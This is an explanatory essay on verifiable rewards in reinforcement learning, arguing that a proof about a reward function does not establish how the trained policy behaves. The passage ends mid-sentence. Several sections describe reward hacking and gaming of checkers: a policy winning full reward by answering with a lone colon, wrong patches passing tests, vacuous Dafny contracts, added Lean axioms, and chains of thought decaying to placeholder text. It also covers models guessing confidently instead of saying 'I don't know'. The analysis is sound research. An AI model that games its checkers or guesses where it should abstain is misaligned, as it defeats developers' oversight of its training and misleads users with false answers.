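# Verified reward functions and verified policy behaviour: why a proof about one is not a proof about the other

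## What can a correctness guarantee be about?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its outputs instead of from being shown the right answers. The system produces an action or a piece of text, a scoring rule returns a number, and a training procedure changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

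For some tasks, the scoring rule is a short program, and its programmers can prove that it gives the right score in every case. The proof shows which behaviour scores well, but not how the trained system behaves. The two are different objects, so a theorem about the scoring rule applies to the trained system only with extra premises, and vice versa.

### Policies, rewards and the training loop

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the language-model case in a few symbols. An input $x$ is a prompt, such as a question, and an output $y$ is a response. The policy $\pi$ is the trained system seen as a rule: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces $y$ in response to $x$. (A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens.) The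 reward function $R$ gives a number $R(x,y)$ to each pair. If prompts come from a distribution $D$, the expected reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

which is the average score the policy would get over endlessly many prompts. For a robot, $x$ is the current situation and $y$ an action. The action changes the next situation, and the rewards add up over a whole run.

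Nobody can compute $J$ exactly for a language model, since there are far too many possible responses to list. Training works from samples instead. In each round the procedure draws a prompt, has the current policy generate a group of $G$ responses, scores each of them, and takes the group's mean score $\bar R$. It then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in the direction

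$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\bigl(R(x,y_i)-\bar R\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The gradient term points towards parameters that make response $y_i$ more probable. Each update therefore makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. (Han and Hu also weight each term to correct for differences between the policy that generated the responses and the one being trained.) The reward function affects the update only through its scores for responses the policy produced. If all $G$ responses get the same score, every bracket is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

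A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) writes $J^*$ for the highest expected reward and calls a policy $\pi$ $\varepsilon$-optimal when its expected reward $J(\pi)$ is at least $J^*-\varepsilon$. These definitions rank policies against one another but don't specify which policy a given training run will produce.

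### Four claims

A specification is an exact statement of which outputs are acceptable. Write $S(x,y)$ when output $y$ is acceptable for input $x$. A specification may itself fail to capture what the designers want, but suppose for now that it does capture it. Someone who advertises a "correctness guarantee" for a system trained by reinforcement learning could still mean any of these:

1. The reward claim: the reward matches the specification. For all $x$ and $y$, $R(x,y)=1 \iff S(x,y)$, and the reward is 0 otherwise.
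2. The optimum claim: every optimal policy meets the specification. For every $\pi$ with $J(\pi)=J^*$, every $x$ that $D$ can produce and every $y$, $\pi(y\mid x)>0 \Rightarrow S(x,y)$.
3. The policy claim: the trained policy $\hat\pi$ meets the specification. Either this holds on every input in a stated set $X$, so that for all $x\in X$ and all $y$, $\hat\pi(y\mid x)>0\Rightarrow S(x,y)$; or it holds with high probability over a stated distribution $Q$, so that $\Pr_{x\sim Q,\,y\sim\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[S(x,y)]\ge 1-d$.
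4. The output claim: this one output meets the specification, $S(x_0,y_0)$.

The two versions of the policy claim correspond to two families of methods for examining trained networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes formal methods, which determine whether any input in a stated set triggers a forbidden action, and probabilistic methods, which bound how likely a forbidden action is. The survey adds that a policy that acts in sequence shapes the distribution of its own inputs, since a robot's action, for example, affects which situation it meets next. Such a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation after a long run, because small errors accumulate.

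The symbol $\hat\pi$ does not occur in the reward claim, so an engineer could prove the claim before any training. It would stay true if the training run crashed after one round, or if somebody substituted a policy that answers "seven" to every prompt. Since the reward claim is consistent with every possible policy, no version of the policy claim follows from it alone.

The output claim is much easier to prove. If the reward function returns 1 on the pair $(x_0,y_0)$, the reward claim implies $S(x_0,y_0)$, whatever produced $y_0$. Screening outputs during deployment relies on this.

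### From a correct reward to a correct policy

When the reward is 0 or 1, the optimum claim follows from the reward claim by a short argument. The expected reward is the probability of an acceptable response, $J(\pi)=\Pr[S(x,y)]$. If every prompt has at least one acceptable response, a policy that always gives one scores 1, the maximum. Every optimal policy therefore scores 1 and must give acceptable responses to every prompt that $D$ can produce, but its responses to other prompts can be anything. For example, if $D$ never produces a number longer than five digits, an optimal policy may give wrong answers for six-digit numbers.

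Guarantees for other reward designs need more assumptions. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) scores a run by its margin, such as how far a vehicle stays from a hazard. The net score it analyses is never positive on a run that violates the specification. The paper proves that every policy with the highest expected score meets the specification with probability 1, provided that runs have a bounded length, the environment has no randomness after the start, the policy chooses among finitely many actions, and almost every starting point allows a run with a positive score.

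Without the condition on randomness, the result can fail. For example, a reckless policy might satisfy the specification nine times in ten with a margin of 10 and otherwise narrowly violate it, scoring near 0, while a careful policy always satisfies it with a margin of 1. The reckless policy averages about 9 and the careful one averages 1, so maximising this reward selects the policy that violates the specification in a tenth of its runs.

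Even where the optimum claim holds, training may not reach the optimum. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained policies to reach a target while avoiding hazards, with two million steps of experience in each of 20 training runs. The policies met the specification in 85% of test episodes in a gridworld and in 64% in a continuous domain where a point mass steers around circular hazards. The theorem does not cover the continuous domain, which has infinitely many actions. It does cover the gridworld if moves there are deterministic and every start allows a safe route. In that case, the failures in the other 15% of episodes are due entirely to training not reaching the optimum. The competing methods did no better on either task, so an unusually poor training procedure does not explain these results.

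A teaching tool isolates this gap more cleanly, because its world is small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) starts the learner in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and later rewards count for 5% less per step of delay. Two pits end the episode with a penalty of 10. Jueng then changed the pit's reward to +5. A pit four steps from the start is now worth about 4.0 after discounting, while the goal, eight steps away, is worth 6.38, so the optimal policy still leads to the goal. In all ten training runs, however, the learned policy led into a pit. The nearer pit kept ending episodes before the learner could find the goal, so its estimates rarely reflected the goal's higher value.

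At a pit reward of +20, the learned policy also ends in a pit in all ten runs, but here the optimal policy does too, as it does for any pit reward above about 7.77. Someone who saw only the behaviour could not tell the +5 and +20 cases apart. Jueng reports first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly written reward.

The reward function in the +5 case is plainly faulty because it rewards falling into a pit, but its optimal policy from the start state still does what the designer wants. So an optimal policy can be correct even when the reward is not, and neither a correct reward nor a correct optimal policy was enough to determine what training produced.

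In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) make explicit the assumption needed to connect a reward to behaviour. They define alignment as a property of the policy. A robot's policy is $\varepsilon$-value aligned when, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward function is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best achievable. To infer this property from the robot's own reward function, they assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its reward. A rational robot is aligned if every policy optimal for its reward function is also optimal for the human's. However, a newly trained policy may not be rational in this sense.

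So in practice, an argument for the policy claim has to add three premises. The optimisation premise is that training came close enough to the optimum. The coverage premise is that the training prompts, and the policy's own attempts at them, included the cases that matter. The use premise is that later inputs resemble the training inputs, or that the policy copes with the difference.

### An exact checker for addition

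In a hypothetical example, a policy is trained to add two three-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed. The checker computes the sum in exact integer arithmetic and returns 1 if the response matches it and 0 otherwise. The checker has a correctness proof. Every such sum has some chance of appearing in training, but 99% of training prompts need no carrying, like 123 + 456, and 1% do, like 128 + 456. The trained policy adds each column separately and drops every carry, so it answers 574 to 128 + 456 instead of 584.

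Its expected reward is

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0=0.99.$$

The checker has no errors and correctly returns 0 on every carrying prompt, so the reward claim is true. The optimum claim is also true, because a policy that adds properly scores 1 and any policy that scores 1 must get the carrying prompts right. But the every-input version of the policy claim is false.

The probabilistic version depends on the distribution of prompts. It holds with $d=0.01$ over the training prompts, but users might type in numbers whose digits are all equally likely. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less, so a three-column sum avoids carrying with probability $0.55^3\approx 0.17$. The policy and the proof about its reward function are unchanged, but the policy is now wrong on about 83% of prompts.

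More training may not help. All $G$ responses score 1 on a prompt without carrying and 0 on a prompt with carrying. In both cases, each response's score equals the group mean, so the update is zero. The policy stays at 0.99 unless it sometimes produces a correct answer to a carrying prompt, which the update could then reinforce.

Small networks have failed in much this way. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) on five-digit sums. Its average error was low and it handled simple carries, but it did badly on cascades such as 445 + 555, where a carry must pass through several columns. In a follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that the one-layer design is 99% accurate and give as a typical failure an answer of 901 for 555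 + 446, which is 1001. They trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, on data rich in such cascades, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

The rarity of cascades probably doesn't fully explain the failure, since the one-layer network had also trained on data with extra cascades. Quirke and Barez suspected that the network was too small. All these networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, so they are evidence about what a good average can hide, whatever the training method.

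A good average does not always hide a failure. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) studies small networks trained to add two, three or four random numbers. It takes networks with more than 97% accuracy and tests them on sums that have the largest possible carry in every column, which random sampling seldom produces. The networks stayed generally accurate, though less so when they had more numbers to add. Their high average score was compatible with either success or failure on these sums, and inspecting the checker would not have helped anyone predict which would occur.

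Large models have had trouble with carries too. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models, all since superseded, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of error, miscarrying in a borderline column and misaligning the two numbers, accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors seemed independent, with some probability $p$ per borderline column, so the chance of getting $n$ such columns right is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, a sum with one borderline column comes out right 99% of the time, and a sum with fifty comes out right about 61% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the distribution of sums it was measured on.

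### What a correct reward does buy

Defenders of provably correct rewards can reasonably reply that a correct reward removes one real cause of failure and makes the others easier to find. People who train language models on automatic checks, or "verifiable rewards", agree on the first point. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes the strong results of such training in reasoning and coding to rewards that are reliable and that the policy cannot directly manipulate. In the gridworld with the pit at +20, better exploration and longer training only make the policy walk into the pit more reliably, whereas with a correct reward they help the designer.

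The second half rests on the identity $J(\pi)=\Pr[S(x,y)]$, which under the reward claim holds for every policy, optimal or not. The average reward on fresh prompts from $D$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of how often the policy meets the specification on $D$, and the 0.99 in the addition example is a true and useful figure. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a similar result for their margin-based reward. If $U$ is the net score of a run and $U^*$ is the highest score any run can reach, then every policy meets the specification with probability at least $\mathbb{E}[U]/U^*$, because violating runs add nothing positive to the average and satisfying runs add at most $U^*$ each. Here a sound reward leads to a claim about the policy, but only after someone has measured the trained policy's score.

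The same measurement can also be made on prompts that training did not cover. An engineer who suspects a problem with carrying can write a thousand carrying prompts, run the same checker and see a score of zero within minutes. Because the checker is proved correct, the fault is in the policy, whereas a zero from a human rater or a learned model might be the judge's mistake. Alur and colleagues count being able to check independently whether the finished policy satisfies the requirement among the attractions of logical specifications. Someone still has to suspect carrying first, since the checker only grades answers to the prompts that people supply.

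A policy trained on a reward believed to be correct can still behave incorrectly for several reasons. The verifier (the program that computes the reward) may still accept some wrong outputs. A policy near the optimum may fail on cases that matter. Training may stop short of the optimum or never sample the outputs it would need to reward. The policy may also receive inputs in use that are unlike those it was trained on.

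## What does a verifiable reward promise?

The checker in the addition example had a correctness proof, but the term "verifiable reward" does not imply one. The term originally referred to a training method in which a program, rather than a learned model of human opinion, determines whether a response is correct.

### Where the term comes from

In 2024, engineers usually trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checked whether each response was correct. They called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function returned 10 for a correct response and 0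 for any other, and the objective subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour.

Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts that Lambert and colleagues used were mathematics problems with known answers. For these, the function extracted the final answer from the response and compared it with the stored one. The other half combined an instruction with a constraint that a short function could test, such as a word limit. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. A 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. The check worked better alone than with a reward model's score added. When they let the model drift further from its starting behaviour, the average score across all their tests usually fell, so a policy could do well on the checked tasks and get worse elsewhere.

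Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the group first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name suits arithmetic, where each question has one stored answer, better than programming, where many different programs can be correct and tests can check a program without comparing it with a reference solution. The idea is older than either name, and Lambert traces it to systems from 2022 and 2023 that learned from checked answers.

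RLVR became famous in January 2025 through a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards based on two rules. An accuracy rule compared the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. A format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit such models in long training runs.

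The two rules had equal weight, so a correctly formatted response with a wrong answer still earned the format reward. Even in this exemplary case, the total reward did not depend only on whether the answer was right. Later models have far surpassed Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but according to Lambert, the rest of the industry soon made this kind of training a priority.

### Checkable, reproducible or proved

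A reward can be verifiable in three senses. It is checkable if a program can compute it from the prompt and the response without asking a person. It is reproducible if the same prompt and response always get the same score. It is proved if there is a mathematical proof of the reward claim, which is that the score matches a written specification for every prompt and response.

A reward can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a checker stores "3/4" as the answer to 1/2 + 1/4 and compares responses to it character by character. It rejects the correct answer "0.75" every time, so its verdict is reproducible but wrong. A test suite with a time limit is checkable but may not be reproducible, since a slow program can pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. A reward model with fixed weights and no random sampling should also return the same score each time, so reproducibility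 does not distinguish simple programs from learned judges.

Lambert and colleagues describe their check as a deterministic function, which makes it checkable and reproducible. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) names three properties that make a checker's verdicts useful as rewards, and correctness is not one of them. The verdicts are deterministic, they need no human annotation, and each refusal can be traced to a named rule.

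Only a proof gives a correctness guarantee, and that guarantee is relative to the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting task requires only that the output list be in ascending order. A checker that provably implements this rule accepts the empty list as the answer to every prompt. The designers also wanted the output to contain the same items as the input, but they left that out of the specification. The empty list is an accepted error, an output that passes the verifier but is wrong by the intended standard. The checker and its proof are both correct, but a proof only relates a program to its formal specification, so it cannot reveal that the specification omits something its writers intended.

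### What different checkers establish

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Passing them doesn't establish that the program is correct on other inputs or that it runs in a reasonable time. In Lambert's example, a model must write a function `fib(n)` that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number, and three tests check that `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1 and `fib(10)` is 55. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for every other input passes all three. The short recursive function that Lambert gives as the model's response also passes. It is correct, but it calls itself so often that `fib(100)` would take about 36,000 years at a billion calls per second.

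Some checkers apply to actions instead of answers. Yu works with agents, language models that act through software tools such as a bank's transfer function. A compiler turned a one-page security policy into rules, each listing the tools it covers, a condition and the policy sentence behind it. The checker tests only whether each tool call is allowed under these rules, so it needs no stored answer. However, Yu reports that three of the conditions in use do not match the sentences they are meant to enforce.

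The strongest checkers work with proofs. Dafny is a programming language in which each function can have a contract that specifies which inputs are permitted and what must be true of the outputs. Its verifier tries to prove automatically that the function meets the contract on every permitted input. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a finished proof.

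| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open | Does it need a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The extracted answer equals the stored one | Whether the stored answer is right, and how the response arrived at its own | Yes |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and any property the tests do not measure | It needs expected results for the tested inputs, but no model solution |
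| Rules compiled from a written policy | No action in the run broke a compiled rule | Whether the rules match the policy, whether the policy covers the case, and whether the agent did the task | No |
| Program verifier, such as Dafny | The program meets its contract on every permitted input, provided the verifier is sound and any added assumptions are true | Whether the contract captures the intent, and usually speed and memory use | No, but it needs a contract |
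| Proof checker, such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms used | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and whether any added axioms are true | No, but it needs a formal statement |

Answer matching limits training to questions that someone has already answered. The other methods can grade solutions to problems whose answers nobody has written down, which is one reason the name "ground truth" did not fit.

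With Dafny and Lean, the value of the reward depends on who writes the statement to be proved. If a policy writes both the program and its contract, it can earn the reward with a contract that requires nothing of the output, which any terminating program meets. If a policy may add axioms in Lean, it can add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The designers therefore have to fix the statement in advance and restrict the assumptions. Acceptance then covers every permitted input, and the main remaining risk of accepting an error is that the designers' statement is wrong.

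### Soundness and completeness

Logicians separate two ways in which a verifier can be right. Write $V(x,y)=1$ when the verifier accepts output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $S(x,y)$, as before, when the output meets the specification. The verifier is sound if it accepts only acceptable outputs,

$$V(x,y)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; S(x,y),$$

and complete if it accepts all of them,

$$S(x,y)\;\Rightarrow\; V(x,y)=1.$$

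The reward claim requires both soundness and completeness. Either one alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

With a 0/1 reward, the average reward $J(\pi)$ is the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's output. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, this probability is at most $\Pr[S(x,y)]$, so the average reward can only understate how often the policy meets the specification. If the verifier is complete but unsound, the average can only overstate it. Soundness alone guarantees that any single accepted output meets the specification. In training, an unsound verifier can reinforce wrong outputs, and an incomplete one can discourage correct ones.

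The three Fibonacci tests are complete for correct programs that finish in time, but they are not sound. The text comparison that rejects "0.75" is sound but not complete. A wrong entry in an answer key makes a checker neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. Yu's compiled rules are sometimes too strict. In 26 of the 71 successful runs that contained a call the checker would refuse, the user had asked for the refused action. If the designers intended to allow whatever users request, those 26 refusals are mistakes, even where the checker applied its rules exactly.

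Program verifiers sacrifice some completeness for soundness. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so a sound automatic verifier that always stops must fail to accept some correct programs. When this happens in Dafny, the user sees a time-out or a request for more hints.

Lean's kernel has an easier task because it does not search for a proof. The policy has to find the proof, which is the hard part, and the kernel then checks each step mechanically. If the specification is "this text is a valid proof of this statement", a correct kernel with enough time and memory is both sound and complete.

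### What the answer check leaves open about reasoning

Now suppose that the checker for a set of mathematics problems is sound and complete, so that it accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one. Current models usually write a chain of thought before they answer, so a response $y$ consists of a chain $c$ and an answer $a$. The reward depends only on $a$. Two policies that give the same answers to each problem with the same frequencies therefore have the same expected reward, even if one writes careful derivations and the other writes nonsense.

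The training update nevertheless changes the whole response, so it also reinforces any mistaken steps in a response that still reached the correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an outcome reward does not show which step caused success or failure. Engineers can instead score the individual steps, but these process rewards are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

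People read these chains to judge whether to trust an answer, so it matters whether training on answers alone makes the chains meaningful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. The researchers cut the chain off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives its original final answer. They then average the distance between each $p_k$ and the probability $p_T$ after the full chain:

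$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T).$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, which is 0 when the probabilities are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. A CIR near 0 means the answer was settled at or near the start of the chain. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. If the probability jumps from 0 to 1 a third of the way through, CIR is a third of its maximum, even if the model spent the rest of the chain usefully checking its work.

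Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the chain makes sense on its own. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the reasoning, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. They call the test permissive because a chain can pass with some of its steps missing.

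The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with rule-based scoring. The tasks included ciphers, small sudokus and matrix manipulations, with 20,000 training examples for each. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the matrix puzzles, accuracy could improve while the reasoning chains shrank to vague plans or partial restatements of the question.

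In an extreme case, another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, was trained on Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle. By the end of training, its entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning in words. To check, they repeated the training with a prompt that demanded an immediate answer. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly scored about 5 percentage points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, the models that reasoned first scored 18 points higher. The chains therefore tended to become empty on tasks where the model did not need them.

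Harder problems gave a different result. When the researchers trained on the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The puzzle results may not carry over to much larger systems, because all the models had at most 7 billion parameters and SR generally improved during training in the largest of them.

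The study also found two remedies. The first, tested on eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, was to train the model to imitate worked explanations from a stronger model before applying the answer reward. With 64 explanations, CIR reached about 0.4 instead of about 0.05, and SR reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which generally improved both measures at similar accuracy. But the SR bonus depends on GPT-4o mini's reading of the chain, so it brings a learned judge back into a reward that had depended only on rules.

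### The case that answer rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers pushes models towards correct reasoning, even though the checker never examines the reasoning. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes a correct chain. A correct chain leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and an incorrect chain with probability $\beta$. Their key assumption is that a pretrained model is more likely to reach the right answer from correct reasoning than from incorrect reasoning ($\alpha>\beta$).

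In a large group of responses, the average reward is close to $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$. Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of chain gives

$$\alpha-\bigl(p\alpha+(1-p)\beta\bigr)=(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)>0$$

for a correct chain and

$$\beta-\bigl(p\alpha+(1-p)\beta\bigr)=-p(\alpha-\beta)<0$$

for an incorrect one. The training update therefore makes correct chains more likely on average. (The algorithm they analyse also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does not change the signs.) Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. If a model has a mistaken belief that tends to produce right answers, training can reinforce the mistake.

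They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Judged by answers alone, the untrained model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability $1-0.999^{1024}\approx 0.64$. Wen and colleagues therefore also required that the same attempt contain a correct chain, as judged by another language model. By this stricter count the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. (Researchers still dispute whether such training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable.)

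The push towards correct reasoning stops early, though. Wen and colleagues repeated the training run and looked at the questions that the policy had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the median share of correct answers with a correct chain of reasoning was only about 0.7. The exact share depends on the judge model that graded the chains, as there were too many to check by hand. Once every response in a group scores 1, the update is zero, as in the addition example, so the reward doesn't correct the remaining flawed chains.

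The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. A chain can be correct and still have no influence on the answer. Under the theorem, chains should decay on puzzles that a model can solve directly. The model is then about as likely to answer correctly after a bad chain as after a good one, so the difference $\alpha-\beta$ is close to zero and training puts little pressure on the model to reason well. On hard mathematics the difference should be larger, which fits the improvement that Yu and colleagues saw on MATH. Neither team estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the puzzles, so this explanation is a conjecture. The theorem describes an average tendency during training, and a correct answer from the trained policy is not enough evidence that the reasoning before it is correct.

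### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

An exact answer check also affects what a policy learns to do when it does not know the answer. Suppose its best guess is right with probability $q$. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and abstaining ("I don't know") both score 0. The expected reward is $q$ for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever $q>0$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove more generally that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

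The training update has the same bias. If a policy guesses with probability $g$ and otherwise abstains, its average reward is $gq$. In expectation, a guess scores $q-gq=(1-g)q$ above that average, and an abstention scores $gq$ below it. This is the calculation from Wen and colleagues' theorem with guesses in place of correct chains, $\alpha=q$ and $\beta=0$, so the mechanism that favours correct reasoning also favours guessing.

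The pressure to guess is weak on questions the policy can only answer by luck. Suppose it guesses a stranger's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and training samples 16 responses per question, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Only about 4% of groups will contain a correct guess. In the rest, every response scores 0, so the scores don't change the policy. But there is never any pressure towards "I don't know", because that answer never scores above its group's average.

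Whether a 0 for "I don't know" is a fault in the reward depends on the specification. If the specification accepts only the right answer, the 0 is correct and the reward claim holds. If the designers would rather have an honest "I don't know" than a wrong answer, that specification doesn't capture what they want. Improving the answer checker wouldn't fix this, because the checker already scores every answer correctly.

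A penalty for wrong answers can fix it. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth 0. Guessing is then worthwhile only if

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which simplifies to $q>t$. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

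Kalai and colleagues aim their argument mainly at the public tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". They also show that models should make such errors before any reinforcement learning. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only to imitate that text should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. So the 0/1 reward can preserve or strengthen a model's tendency to guess, but it is not the only source of that tendency.

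Guessing is not always bad. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that grading without penalties encourages models to attempt every question, but adds that failed attempts can be useful in work such as programming. A wrong attempt does little harm beyond using computing time if a sound verifier checks each program before anyone uses it, whereas a user may act on a false statement that nobody has checked.

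The company's AA-Omniscience test measures how often current models guess. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A grading model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not by the number it answered. In 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions incorrectly.

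In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, both at maximum effort, often guessed despite the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so for 51%, with no loss of accuracy.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the reward. The two models may also differ in size, training text and later stages of training, and the rates do not show which difference produced the drop. The rates also cover different questions for each model, since the questions that a more knowledgeable model cannot answer are harder. Measuring the reward's effect would require training the same starting model twice on the same questions, once scoring wrong answers the same as "I don't know" and once scoring them lower.

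## What if the verifier is almost right?

Most verifiers in use make some mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. Test suites and language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one audit of software-repair tasks, an attacking program found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sample. Some language-model judges can be made to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

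The colon example shows why a low error rate is weak evidence of safety: the rate is an average over the outputs of a particular policy. Before training, a policy almost never answers with a lone colon, so this fault adds almost nothing to the measured rate. If a policy answers every prompt with a colon, the same verifier gives it the full reward, and all of its outputs are accepted errors. During training, once a colon passes in a group where other responses fail, the next update makes colons more likely.

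### How accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this process with two numbers. The acceptance probability $p$ is the chance that the verifier accepts the policy's output, and $q$ is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. For a 0/1 reward, $p$ is also the average reward. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so the policy produces a correct output with probability $p(1-q)$ and an accepted error with probability $pq$.

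Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.80 and $q$ from 0.10 to 0.50. The average reward rises by 0.30, so the run looks successful to an engineer who watches only the reward. But the share of correct outputs falls from $0.50\times0.90=0.45$ to $0.80\times0.50=0.40$, and the share of accepted errors rises from 0.05 to 0.40.

Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, the probability of a correct output changes at the rate

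$$(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain from more acceptance, and the second is the loss from a worse mix. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever $p\dot q>(1-q)\dot p$. At the start of the example, correctness falls only if $q$ rises more than 1.8 points for every point $p$ rises. By the end, that threshold has dropped to 0.63 points. If $p$ and $q$ move in a straight line between the two states, correctness rises to 0.46 before falling to 0.40, so an early check on correct answers would have shown improvement.

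What makes $q$ rise? Moya and colleagues sort outputs into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which a small change of the network's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward in tiny steps, $q$ grows exactly when

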